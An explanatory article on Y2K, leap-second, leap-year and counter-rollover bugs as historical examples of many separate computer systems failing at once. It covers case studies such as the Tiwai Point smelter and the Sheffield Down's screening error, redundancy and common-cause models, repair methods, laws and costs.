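# Y2K, leap seconds and GPS rollovers as precedents for many systems failing at once

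## How can one date break many separate computers at once?

Computers with different owners and no connection to each other can stop working at the same moment if their programs share a mistake about dates. The best-known example is the year-2000 problem, or Y2K. Much software stored only the last two digits of the year, so it could not tell 2000 from 1900. Some computers have also hung on leap seconds, the single seconds that timekeepers add to official time to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. GPS can cause trouble too, because its satellites broadcast the date as a week number that returns to zero every 1,024 weeks.

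Y2K was by far the most expensive of these. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, puts the worldwide cost of preparing for it at $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for this figure is thin. People still argue about whether the money prevented anything. The argument also matters for AI, because many organisations now run copies of the same few models, and every copy of a model has the same faults.

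A synchronized failure happens when many separately run systems fail at or very near the same moment. Its shared trigger is the single condition, such as a date, that sets off the same fault in all of them.

### The smelters of 31 December 1996

Three years before the millennium, all 660 computers that controlled the aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point, in the south of New Zealand, hung at midnight. The control program could not handle the 366th day of the leap year 1996. Staff ran the smelting lines by hand through the night while they looked for the cause, and restored normal production by mid-afternoon. By then, five smelting cells had overheated beyond repair because no computer was regulating their temperature. The general manager, David Brewer, expected replacements to cost more than NZ$1 million.

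Two hours after Tiwai Point, the same thing happened at the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania, where clocks run two hours behind New Zealand's. Both plants used the same program, which computer staff at the aluminium company Comalco had written.

These details come from a New Zealand Press Association report of January 1997. *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024) reprints much of it, and *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 1995), a casebook that Neumann updated until 2000, cites it from the 8 January issue of the Wellington newspaper The Dominion. The agency gave the time as midnight on New Year's Eve. This most likely means the start of 31 December, when day 366 began, and Gergely reads it that way too.

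A later version of the story has a happier ending. Thomas quotes it from a 1999 report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded. In this version, the first plant to fail is in Western Australia, but a few lines later the operators in Tasmania hear about "the New Zealand plant shutdown", switch to manual control in time and save millions of dollars. The rescue probably never happened, since the account contradicts itself about which plant failed first, and according to the press report from the week after the event, Bell Bay failed at the expected time. The Center's version also gives a mechanism, which the press report does not: the program subtracted the number of days already counted from 366, got zero on 31 December, and could only work with a positive number.

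Warnings of this kind have worked elsewhere, though. On 1 November 1992 the clocks in a line of Tandem computers failed at 3 p.m. local time. New Zealand reached 3 p.m. first, and the bank Westpac lost cash machines and shop payment terminals there. The fault moved west with the clock for four more hours before engineers identified the error and reported a fix, in time to spare Europe. According to Neumann, some sites in later time zones avoided the fault by moving their clocks past 3 p.m. in advance, and others set theirs back two years. It also helped that the day was a Sunday. At the end of the same year a leap-year fault in NCR cash machines corrupted the magnetic stripes on bank cards in New Zealand, and NCR released a fix quickly enough to limit the trouble further west.

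Countries where midnight comes later can learn from failures in New Zealand only if the trigger is a local time. A leap second or a GPS rollover happens at the same instant worldwide, so no country gets an early warning from another.

### How a computer keeps the date

Every computer keeps its calendar with a circuit that counts the steady oscillations of a quartz crystal. Some clock chips count in years, months and days, while others hold a single growing number that software must convert into a date. Kopp (1999), in *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, separates five layers through which a date passes: the clock chip, the driver software that reads the chip, the system's libraries of common routines, the application's own libraries, and the application itself. If any layer drops part of the year, the system has the fault.

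Kopp uses a rule from reliability engineering, which multiplies the probabilities that each component works to get the probability that the whole chain works. If each of the five layers had a 95% chance of being sound, all five would be sound about 77% of the time. The rule assumes that the layers fail independently, but Kopp's own account gives reason to doubt this. Memory was scarce at every level, so chip designers and programmers had the same motive to leave out the same two digits.

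The first cause of date errors is a shortened field. The clock chip in IBM's PC AT and its imitators updated only the last two digits of the year. The century was stored in a separate memory location, normally set to 19, and what happened when 99 became 00 depended on the start-up software, which differed between manufacturers. Many later versions handled the change correctly, but one from 1994–95 accepted only dates from 1994 to 1999 and reset the clock to 1994 if it found any other date. Thomas points out that factories widely used rack-mounted PCs to control equipment, so the problem extended well beyond offices.

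The second way is for a counter to exceed the largest number it can store. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and if the program reserves half of them for negative numbers, the highest it can hold is 32,767. Adding one more makes the counter roll over, meaning that it returns to zero or, in this case, jumps to a large negative number. Neumann gives two examples from 1989. A hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that counted days from 1 January 1900 collapsed on 19 September. The Michigan Terminal System, an operating system for large shared computers, counted from 1 March 1900, and it crashed at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne on 16 November. Installations on the American east coast followed five hours later, and then others across the country. The two programs were unrelated, but they used the same size of counter and counted from dates two months apart, so they failed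 two months apart.

A counter that starts from a fixed date in history reaches its limit on every machine at once. Neumann also lists a fault in Windows 95 and 98, present on a vast number of PCs, that hung the machine after 49.7 days, when a 32-bit count of milliseconds was full. That count started when the user switched the machine on, so each PC reached the limit at its own time, and no one day was worse than another.

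The third way is for computers to take the time from an outside source. ABB, which makes industrial control systems, says these systems typically synchronize to an external clock, which at the time of Y2K was increasingly a radio clock or GPS. Even a correct signal can do damage. When Germany moved to summer time in 1993, a steelworks that took its time from the national radio signal saw the clock go from 1:59 to 3:00 in one minute. The plant's computer treated this as an hour of cooling, the operator went ahead, and still-molten steel splattered over part of the works. On the same night, the Bavarian police computer system stopped at 3:00. In Colorado Springs, a computer failed to receive the time properly from the atomic clock in Boulder, which disturbed the signals at 22 school crossings. One child died at a crossing and another was injured.

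### Why rival products have the same fault

Both Comalco smelters failed because they ran the same program. When competing products fail together, it is often because they contain the same part. EPRI's *A Primer on Embedded Systems* (1998), written for the American electricity industry, covers embedded systems, the computers built into equipment such as pumps, lifts and factory controllers. Equipment makers sometimes designed these themselves, but more often they bought them ready-made from specialist firms. A plant manager who bought from two brands to be safe could easily end up with the same clock in both.

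On 29 February 2024, self-service payment terminals failed at petrol stations of five competing companies in New Zealand: Allied Petroleum, Gull, Z Energy, Waitomo and BP. Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) traces the failures to terminals from a single supplier, Invenco, whose chief executive confirmed a leap-year fault in the software. The pumps were down for more than ten hours.

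The part that systems share can be even less visible than a terminal. On leap day 1992, a PC mail program called UUPC froze its users' machines, and a Windows newsreader also locked up. Different people had written the two programs, but both had used the same Borland compiler, and one of its date routines hung on 29 February. UUPC's author tried to warn users by e-mail, but according to Neumann, many of them got the warning only after they had found their PCs hung in the mail program.

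Programmers also create the same fault without sharing any code. Alan Greenspan, then the head of the US central bank, told Congress in 1998 that he had written programs in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved by leaving the "19" out of years. Thousands of other programmers made the same choice for the same reason, and it was sensible at the time.

All these copies survive until the day because nothing goes wrong before it. Most bugs are found through use. Code of Matt's *On the Life Cycle of a Leap Year Bug* describes the usual sequence, in which a customer hits the problem and complains, and a developer fixes it. With thousands of customers doing different things, somebody usually hits it early. But if only day 366 can trigger a fault, no customer will run into it before then. A plant can run a program like Comalco's for years, and each day without trouble looks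 like evidence that the program is sound.

### Independent failures, cascades and common causes

Failures are independent when one does not make another more likely, as when a disk wears out in one office and a power supply burns out in another. In a cascade, failures spread because one system depends on another. For example, a bank's card terminals stop working when the telephone exchange they rely on fails. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several components fail, whether or not they are connected, and a backup may be one of them.

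The remedies differ too. Cutting the connections between systems stops a cascade, but it would not have helped the smelters, which were in different countries and failed two hours apart because midnight reached them at different times. Thomas, who ran Deloitte's international Y2K services, considers the particular danger of Y2K to be that many unrelated systems could fail simultaneously.

Real incidents can combine a shared fault with a cascade. In 1990 AT&T's long-distance telephone network in the United States collapsed for nine hours and blocked over 50 million calls. A software upgrade had put a one-line error into the recovery software of all 114 switches. When two messages arrived close together, a switch shut down to reset itself. As it came back, it sent its backlog to its neighbours in closely timed messages that could make them shut down too. This cascade could spread through the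 whole network only because, as *All Circuits are Busy Now* describes, every switch had the same error. The backup processors also had it and shut down in the same way.

Simultaneous failures are harder to handle than scattered ones, mostly because people plan repairs for the average day. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. About 10 fail on an ordinary day. A crew that can repair 20 a day seems more than enough, since more than 20 systems will fail on fewer than two days in a thousand. But if 30% of the systems share a date fault, 300 fail on the day it is triggered, and the crew needs 15 days to repair them.

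Even that is optimistic, because ordinary failures continue in the meantime. If they take up their usual 10 of the crew's 20 repairs a day, only 10 a day are left for the date failures, and the backlog lasts about 30 days. Yet the date fault would raise the year's total by only 8%, adding 300 failures to about 3,650 ordinary ones.

The 30% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Thomas quotes the International Y2K Cooperation Center on a test by the food company Kraft, which checked 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 of them used dates, and about 4% of those, or roughly three, had a problem with 2000. At that rate, 1,000 systems would produce about four extra failures, fewer than on a normal day. A British government report that Thomas cites gives much higher figures, with around 15% of embedded systems in manufacturing failing their tests, although a system can fail a compliance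 test and still work.

The example also assumes that every repair takes a person's time, but sometimes one correction fixes every machine. At Tiwai Point, staff had 660 computers running again within a day, and Invenco sent a single update to its terminals worldwide. In cases like these, the delay comes from finding the fault, and the queue forms only if someone then has to visit each machine or replace a chip. Even a few hours' delay can do damage, as it did at Tiwai Point, where five smelting cells were ruined.

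### When the backup has the same fault

The usual protection against failure is a spare. If two identical units each fail independently with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so adding the spare makes the system a hundred times less likely to fail.

Engineers have long distrusted calculations that simply multiply the failure probabilities of a main unit and its backup. In *system availibility*, a thread on a forum for control engineers, Paul Gruhn of Moore Process Automation warned Nagori against this because spares can go untested, not take over when they should, or fail from the same cause as the main unit. He doubted that a backup could ever give much more than a ten- to hundredfold improvement.

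The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a common cause into the calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a unit fails, and let β (beta) be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that strikes all the units together. Two units then both fail with a probability of roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the common cause and the second is two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01:

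| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the pair is ten times more likely to fail than multiplying the two units' failure probabilities would suggest. A third unit then adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. If every failure has a common cause, spares don't reduce the risk at all.

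If anything, the model understates the risk from date faults. Engineers estimate β from past failures, which can't include failures caused by a date that hasn't arrived yet. Two controllers might run side by side for ten years with almost no shared breakdowns, which would produce a low estimate. But if the date stops one controller when it arrives, it also stops the other, and the figure of 0.01 no longer applies.

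In 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center warned about programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run things like production lines and safety shutdown systems. The Center expected many of them to be unaffected, but those that were affected tended to fail badly, because the date was central to how they worked and they had little memory to spare for handling errors. "Redundancy is no help here," the Center wrote in the passage that Thomas quotes, because the second controller has a similar design and the date will affect it in the same way.

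A spare of a different design could keep working when the main computer fails, provided it doesn't contain the same clock. The Tandem sites that set their clocks back two years used a cruder method, which kept the machines from ever reaching the moment of failure. An identical spare is still useful for testing before the date. Kopp had helped to design a monitoring system for a gas pipeline in which the standby unit followed the live data but could not send commands to the compressor stations. Engineers could set the clock on such a standby forward to 31 December 1999 and watch what happened at midnight while the other unit kept running the pipeline.

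## What was the year-2000 problem, and how was it repaired?

A program that stores only two digits of the year calculates a person's age by subtracting the birth year's digits from the current year's. For someone born in 1950, this correctly gave 99 − 50 = 49 in 1999, but a year later it gave 00 − 50 = −50. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026), which uses this example, explains that some programs would carry on because nothing important depended on the result, others would store the wrong age and corrupt a database, and some would stop altogether. It was almost impossible to predict which of these a given system would do, so somebody had to check it.

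Comparisons between dates went wrong in the same way. A program that read 00 as 1900 would treat a tin expiring in January 2000 as decades out of date. Thomas tells of a British supermarket, said to be Marks & Spencer, whose computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat for this reason in the late 1980s. According to Columbia Engineering's oral history of Y2K, the shop ordered a replacement, which had the same problem. People over 100 could run into the fault at any time. Neumann records that G.C. Blodgett's car insurance rate tripled at age 101 because the program read the age as 1 and treated everyone under 20 as a teenager.

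Programs also sorted records by date. In the common format of two-digit year, month and day, 31 December 1999 is 991231 and 1 January 2000 is 000101, so an ascending sort puts the newest record at the front of the file, ahead of those from the 1960s. A program that assumes the last record is the latest will then miss it.

Thomas lists several related faults. DOS, the operating system on most PCs, accepted only dates from 1980 to 2099. If the start-up software passed it the year 1900, DOS went back to 1980. The owner could often fix this by setting the date once by hand. Until then, every restart reset the PC to the same day, so files from different days got the same date and backups became unreliable. The start-up software that reset clocks to 1994 was worse, because no program could override it. The owner had to replace either that software or the whole PC.

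Programs could also mishandle the leap year in 2000. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is also divisible by 100, but years divisible by 400 are still leap years, so 2000 was one. Programmers who knew the 100-year exception but not the 400-year rule got 2000 wrong, while those who knew only to divide by 4 got it right by accident. Thomas's teams never found a PC with this fault, though some companies insisted on checking.

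Some programmers had also used 99 in the year field to mark the last record in a file, or 00 to mark records that the program should ignore. Their programs could then treat a real record from 1999 as the end of the file, or ignore one from 2000.

### Why two digits became normal

People began leaving the century out of dates before computers existed, to save space on IBM's punched cards, which had 80 columns with room for about one character each. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, told Columbia Engineering that early computers copied the card layout. Two more characters per record would have been affordable by then, but people still weren't planning as far ahead as 2000.

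In COBOL, the language of much business software, the programmer states the size of each field. PIC 99 reserves two digits, and PIC 9999 reserves four. Robert Bemer (1997), who helped create the language, said that nobody would have had to worry about 2000 if programmers had used the longer form for the year. That is true of much business software, but the longer form would not have fixed clock chips.

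Official standards also accepted two-digit years. The US federal standard, FIPS PUB 4, came out on 1 November 1968. Loeb says it gave dates six digits, two of them for the year, but let users extend the year to four digits if their data covered more than one century. Time reports that in 1967 the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards to settle the question, and that the bureau kept two digits under pressure from the Pentagon.

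The national standard, ANSI X3.30-1971, ended up somewhat stricter. Its draft of January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange* (1970), made two-digit years the rule and allowed four digits as an exception. The final version made four digits the rule but still let users shorten the year to two digits or even one. Loeb describes both standards as specifying six-digit dates, but that fits only the federal one, since the ANSI wording Loeb quotes starts from a four-digit year and lets users shorten it.

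A year stored as a single digit repeats after ten years. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer who became the best-known campaigner on Y2K, told Columbia Engineering about an IBM office system that stored the year this way and malfunctioned on 1 January 1990.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988), a revision of the federal standard, still let users omit the century. Its replacement, NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998), took effect in November 1998 with the stated aim of a smooth change to 2000. None of these standards required anyone to store two-digit years, since they covered data passing between systems and all allowed four digits. But a programmer who preferred two digits could cite a standard that allowed them.

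Bemer's first warning was milder than its later fame suggests. It came in *What's the Date?* (1971), a short article in the Honeywell Computer Journal mostly about putting the year before the month and day. In a note, Bemer advised "extreme caution" in using shorter date forms for mechanical processing, but did not mention the year 2000 or explain what might go wrong. A year earlier, while at General Electric, Bemer had drafted a directive to store dates in the machine as YYMMDD.

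Bemer's 1979 warning in the magazine Interface Age was much clearer. Loeb quotes his statement that without the first two digits "the program may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000". Few people reacted. De Jager had raised the same problem in 1978 with a manager at IBM, who replied that somebody would fix it in the 22 years left. Programmers such as Greenspan had not expected their work to last more than a few years.

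### From inventory to repaired code

A Y2K project started with an inventory of everything that might use a date. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Office software could be just as hard to list, because many firms had lost track of their source code, the human-readable text that programmers need to change a program. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group, and none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Bemer cited an estimate that the source code for up to 40% of old programs had disappeared, but he gave no evidence for it and was selling a repair method that did not need source code.

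The next step was triage, deciding what to repair first and what could wait. The US Air Force sorted its systems into categories by how much its missions depended on them. According to the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the Air Force's Y2K work, the triage broke down because senior leaders would accept no risk. One unit summed up the auditors' position as "If it's got power, check it." One manager spent days answering questions about systems in the lowest category, although the people who ran them said they could make do with pencil and paper. One unit spent months on an inventory that included checking whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000.

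The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits. This was difficult because one program's output was another's input, so changing one meant changing the others. De Jager pointed out that a bank could easily have more than 50,000 programs, and that outside suppliers had to make changes too. Some firms replaced their old systems instead. In Thomas's experience, most of these firms could not resist adding new features, and many of the replacement projects ran so late that the firms cut testing short.

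Windowing was a cheaper repair that kept the two-digit years in the data and had the program work out the century by comparing them with a pivot. The program adds 2000 to years below the pivot and 1900 to the rest. In Thomas's example the pivot is 20, so 00 to 19 mean 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 mean 1920 to 1999. For the person born in 1950, the program now calculates the age in 2000 as 2000 − 1950 = 50.

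Two digits can distinguish only a hundred years. For someone born in 1915, the same program reads the birth year as 2015 and calculates 2000 − 2015 = −15. The right pivot depends on what the dates are for. BMC's *Gregorian Dates*, a page from a software manual, uses a pivot of 56, which leaves plenty of room for future dates but would move a birth in 1950 to 2050.

| Stored year | Meaning with pivot 20 | Meaning with pivot 56 |
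|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 15 | 2015 | 2015 |
| 30 | 1930 | 2030 |
| 50 | 1950 | 2050 |
| 80 | 1980 | 1980 |

If two programs use different pivots, one can send 1930 as 30 and the other will read it as 2030, even though both are working as designed. Companies that exchanged data therefore had to agree on a pivot, sometimes along a whole supply chain.

### What windowing postponed

A program with a pivot of 20 reads the two-digit year 20 as 1920, so the original fault returns on 1 January 2020. Programs that process future dates fail sooner. In 2019, a loan due in 2020 would appear to be 99 years overdue.

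*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned of trouble as pivot years approached and between systems that exchanged two-digit years but used different pivots. Since each firm could choose its own pivot, windowing replaced one worldwide deadline with many smaller ones. Systems that use the same popular pivot can still fail at the same time, though, and in 2017 Thomas wrote that nobody knew how many systems had yet to reach theirs.

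Failures reported in January 2020 fit a pivot of 20, but the date alone doesn't show that a window caused them. Software can also fail at the end of a year because a programmer wrote in a fixed end date, or because a licence or security certificate expired. To show that a window caused a failure, an investigator would need evidence from the program's output or code that it read 20 as 1920.

Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves with the current date and might run from 80 years back to 19 years ahead. Such a window never runs out, but the meaning of old records can change. With this window, a program reads a stored 30 as 1930 in the year 2000, but as 2030 from 2011 onwards.

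Setting the clock back 28 years was an even quicker repair. Weekdays and leap days stayed right, because 1972 and 2000 have the same calendar, but every year the system printed was wrong. The Senate committee wrote that most repairs outside the United States were temporary changes of this kind. That estimate may be little more than an impression, because the committee also admitted that accurate information about other countries had been hard to get.

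### Testing, connections and backup plans

Before anyone could test a system, they had to agree on what it should do. In January 1997 the British standards body BSI published four requirements, which Thomas reproduces. No date may interrupt the system's operation, and the system must treat dates before, during and after 2000 consistently and recognise 2000 as a leap year. The century must also be clear in all stored and exchanged dates, either written out or supplied by an unambiguous rule. A window, which infers the century from a two-digit year, is such a rule, so a system could meet the standard and still fail in 2020.

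The basic test was to set the clock forward. De Jager set a home PC to a few minutes before the end of 1999 and switched it off for ten minutes. When he turned it back on, the clock showed the year as 1984. Companies ran the same test on whole plants and sometimes found serious faults.

Testing each part separately was not enough. Suppliers declared their products compliant, but the National Academies quote a statement from QLogic, a maker of computer components, warning that its products would be compliant only if the rest of the computer was too. In a test at Keesler Air Force Base, systems that had been declared compliant still had date problems. A repaired system could also receive bad dates from a partner that had not finished its own repairs, so teams had to check the data that systems exchanged.

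As the deadline approached, the effort shifted towards contingency plans for how to keep working if a system failed anyway. In August 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, told every federal agency to prepare one. The Air Force already had such plans, but few people had reviewed them, and researchers visiting some bases found that nobody could locate them. Rehearsals could also reveal problems unrelated to dates. A hospital in Oregon rehearsed a power cut and found that the wiring for its new MRI scanners did not connect properly to the backup generators. Jeff Fishburn, who worked on the hospital group's Y2K planning, told Columbia Engineering that staff had about 15 minutes to restore mains power before the magnets suffered damage.

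### What made organisations act

Technical staff knew about the problem well before their managers did. In a British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995, cited by Thomas, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of it, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Financial auditors did much to change this. By 1997, most audit firms had told their clients in writing that essential systems needed certification for 2000. Without it, the auditors might be unable to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. This got the attention of boards, but Thomas says some suppliers took advantage by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy replacements. Visa put pressure on banks more directly, by announcing monthly charges for those whose card terminals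 could not process expiry dates in 2000.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that the rules against fraud applied to what they told investors about Y2K. It also took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, under John Koskinen, set up more than 20 working groups for different parts of the economy. A federal agency chaired each group, and trade associations took part. The Senate committee also describes industries checking one another, with banks assessing the telephone companies, for instance, and the telephone companies assessing the electricity suppliers.

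International coordination came late. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen later said that probably half of the delegates weren't sure why they were there. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later to help governments share what they had learned. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all of them had a serious national programme.

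### How the disclosure act worked

Many organisations owned the same products, so one firm's test results could save others a lot of work. But firms were afraid to share them because a customer might sue if a statement turned out to be wrong. The U.S. *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which became law on 19 October 1998, was meant to remove this fear. *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, a legal article on the new law, quotes President Clinton's explanation that it would protect businesses from liability for inaccurate information if they had shared it honestly and carefully.

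FindLaw's *Year 2000* explains that the act distinguished between a "year 2000 statement" and a "year 2000 readiness disclosure". A statement could be any spoken or written communication about a firm's plans, its tests or its ability to handle dates in 2000. To get the full protection, a firm had to label the communication clearly as a readiness disclosure.

If a manufacturer honestly told a hospital, under the right label, that a pump had passed its tests, but the tests had missed a fault, the act limited the manufacturer's liability for the mistaken statement. If the pump then failed, the act gave no protection against a claim over the failure itself, according to FindLaw. It also did not cover statements made in marketing to individual consumers, in selling securities, or in documents filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission or the banking regulators. The act did let competitors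 share information with less fear of breaking antitrust law.

Congress passed a second law, the Y2K Act, in July 1999 to discourage frivolous lawsuits. It allowed defendants to use a reasonable, good-faith effort to find and repair faults as a defence. According to the National Academies, legal concerns like these made it even harder for the Air Force to leave unimportant systems alone, because staff understood "due diligence" to mean doing everything possible. An Air Force writer had already warned in 1998, before the act, that people might have to testify in court.

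### What it cost

The Senate committee put total US spending at about $100 billion, of which $8.5 billion was federal. It also collected other estimates, including those of the research firms Gartner and International Data Corporation (IDC):

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | $8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
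| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

The federal figure is probably the most reliable, because it covers a single government with its own budget office. The estimates for the whole country differ by more than a factor of two, and the highest worldwide figure comes from a journalist. Organisations had no common method of counting costs, and many assumed one dollar per line of code. The Commerce Department noted that some of the money paid for new equipment and software that firms would have bought eventually, so it is unclear how much went on repairs.

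Even the estimates for a single firm are hard to reconcile. In March 1996, the computing division of the US National Institutes of Health repeated a Gartner estimate that a medium-sized company with 8,000 programs would spend $3.6 million to $4.2 million on the problem, or roughly $500 per program (DCRT 1996). At a dollar a line, each program would have about 500 lines, but Thomas says a typical accounting program has hundreds of thousands.

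Thomas reports that in 1996 the estimated cost of repairing business software on large computers was $1 to $2 a line, and that people expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automatic tools became so good at finding and correcting dates that the cost fell to a few cents a line. For a firm with 10 million lines, that would reduce the cost from at least $10 million to a few hundred thousand dollars.

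This also upset forecasts of who would finish in time. According to a newsletter among Bemer's papers, Congressman Stephen Horn published projections in December 1997 that 14 of the 24 main federal agencies would miss the deadline for their most important systems. The Defense Department would finish in 2012, and the Energy and Labor Departments in 2019. These projections assumed that work would continue at the same pace. According to Thomas, the early starters had paid to develop the new tools, which then allowed countries and companies that had started late to make up the lost time.

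## What failed around 1 January 2000?

Computers failed in about 70 countries around 1 January 2000, but few of the failures did much harm. By the end of February, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had heard of hundreds of failures. It found that staff had corrected most of them quickly and that none had seriously disrupted a country or an industry. An appendix to its final report lists examples from official sources and news reports. The committee thought these sources reliable, but it could not check every case or confirm that a date fault was to blame.

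*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that 80% of failures were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions to a service and 4% caused significant ones. These figures appear in an account of a conference in late January 2000, where Y2K managers from governments, companies and international bodies compared their experiences. Umpleby does not say who counted the failures or how many there were, so the percentages may be only a rough impression. According to the same account, PCs failed most often and embedded systems least.

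The Senate committee's appendix covers most parts of the economy. These examples run roughly from the least to the most serious:

| Sector | What failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Billing in Akron, Ohio | 3,000 customers received mistaken shut-off notices |
| Health care | A tissue processor in a US veterans' hospital | Staff had to run it manually |
| Welfare | Oregon's systems for food stamps and child support | Some payments arrived a day late |
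| Shops | All systems at the chocolate maker Godiva, including tills in New York | The company had them working within three hours |
| Telephones | Long-distance service in central Montana | Wide areas lost it for about three hours |
| Courts | The central court system in Bari, Italy | The system erased data from 1999 |
| Police | Seven of the Navajo Nation's eight dispatch servers | Staff dispatched officers manually until 19 January |

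### Wrong dates, late payments and short outages

Many of the mildest failures were wrong dates on a screen or a letter. Some programs counted the years since 1900 and printed "19" in front of the result. In 2000 the count reached 100, so forecast maps at the French weather service showed the date as 01/01/19100. Thomas also mentions a South Korean court that summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for renting a film for 100 years.

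Faults in payment systems caused more trouble. A fault at a bank that handled transfers for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, delayed $50 million in payments by a day. Health-care providers also sent in claims dated 1900 or 2099, and one contractor had to return about 11,000 of them. Some shops charged credit card customers twice because they had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software, CyberCash. According to Thomas, some banks charged for the same purchase again every day until someone installed the fix. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades.

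The Senate committee refers to an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but its own appendix describes calculation errors in the exchange's system for pricing options and does not mention any halt in trading.

Aviation had some of the clearest cases of many machines failing together. At the rollover, systems that warn of sudden changes in wind near the ground failed at Tampa, Denver, Atlanta, Orlando, Chicago O'Hare and St. Louis. Technicians restarted them, and all were working normally in just over two hours. About ten minutes after the rollover, weather displays for American pilots failed at 16 locations because the system had sent out data dated 2010. At British airfields, the equipment that reports visibility on the runway shut down at 4 a.m., when a routine comparison showed that its date didn't match a master computer's. Thomas, who had audited the air traffic service's Y2K programme,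 says there was never any danger, because the weather was fine and nobody was flying.

The US military had a more serious failure when a faulty repair stopped it processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

### Emergency calls and nuclear plants

The Senate committee lists problems with 911, the American emergency number, in several places, but the date was not always the direct cause. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the system broke down on 29 December during a Y2K test. In Minneapolis, an upgrade caused problems for several hours on 30 January. Thomas also reports that in one Florida county, the link that identifies callers worked only intermittently. Neither source mentions a caller who came to harm.

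Accounts of the nuclear industry differ more. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate appendix lists faults in all four countries but no shutdowns, so the 15 may be a count of plants that had any fault. Seven American plants had minor problems in systems that did not affect safety, and two Spanish plants had trouble with non-critical computers. In Japan, the faults affected weather monitoring at one plant and a substation at another, and Tokyo Electric also had problems with equipment connected to its control rods. The worst case was in Ukraine, where a system failure reduced a plant's output by 45%.

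### The Down's syndrome screening error

The most serious harm came from a laboratory that screened pregnant women for Down's syndrome at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos reconstructs the events from the official inquiry report by Ferres and colleagues (2001).

The screening estimated each woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, using a program that the health service had developed in-house 12 years earlier. The calculation started from the mother's expected age at delivery, because the risk rises with age, and then adjusted the result using measurements of substances in her blood. If the final risk was high enough, the hospital offered amniocentesis, which gives a definite answer but causes a miscarriage in about one case in 200. Most centres set the threshold between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300.

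From January 2000 the program got the mother's age wrong. Suppose a woman's age gives her a risk of 1 in 350 and her blood results double it. Her final risk is 1 in 175, and the hospital offers her the test. If the program uses the wrong age and starts from 1 in 1,500, the same blood results give 1 in 750, and the hospital tells her that her risk is low.

About 4,000 women at nine hospitals were screened for Down's syndrome between 4 January and 24 May 2000, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. The hospitals wrongly told 158 women that they were at low risk, according to Chozos, or 154, according to an early news report, The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*. Most of these women were over 35. Most would still have had a baby without Down's syndrome, because a high-risk result is usually a false alarm.

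Chozos reports that two of the women gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent also reports two abortions, but four births. Four may have been the total number of affected pregnancies, which would reconcile the accounts. The error also delayed the offer of amniocentesis, so women who might have wanted it had less time to decide what to do.

In mid-January a nurse at another hospital had rung the laboratory to say that too few high-risk results were coming back. Soon afterwards she reported that an older woman had received a low-risk result, although her age alone should have made it high. A member of the laboratory staff asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K. The colleague said the tests had gone well, and the laboratory did not log the report.

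A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern several times in the spring and finally put it in writing. On 17 May, antenatal staff asked the laboratory to correct two women's dates of birth. When a technician entered the new dates, the calculated risks did not change, which showed that something was wrong with the program. The man who maintained it found and fixed the fault in 37 minutes on 24 May.

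Thomas gives a different account, in which a health visitor raised the alarm after noticing an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The dates make this very unlikely. Women had the test at around 14 to 18 weeks, so even those tested in early January would not normally have given birth until June.

The inquiry concluded that the service's past success had led to "a degree of overconfidence" in its methods and software. When the results looked odd, staff assumed that the mix of women using the service had changed. The Y2K test also gave the laboratory a reason to dismiss the first warning.

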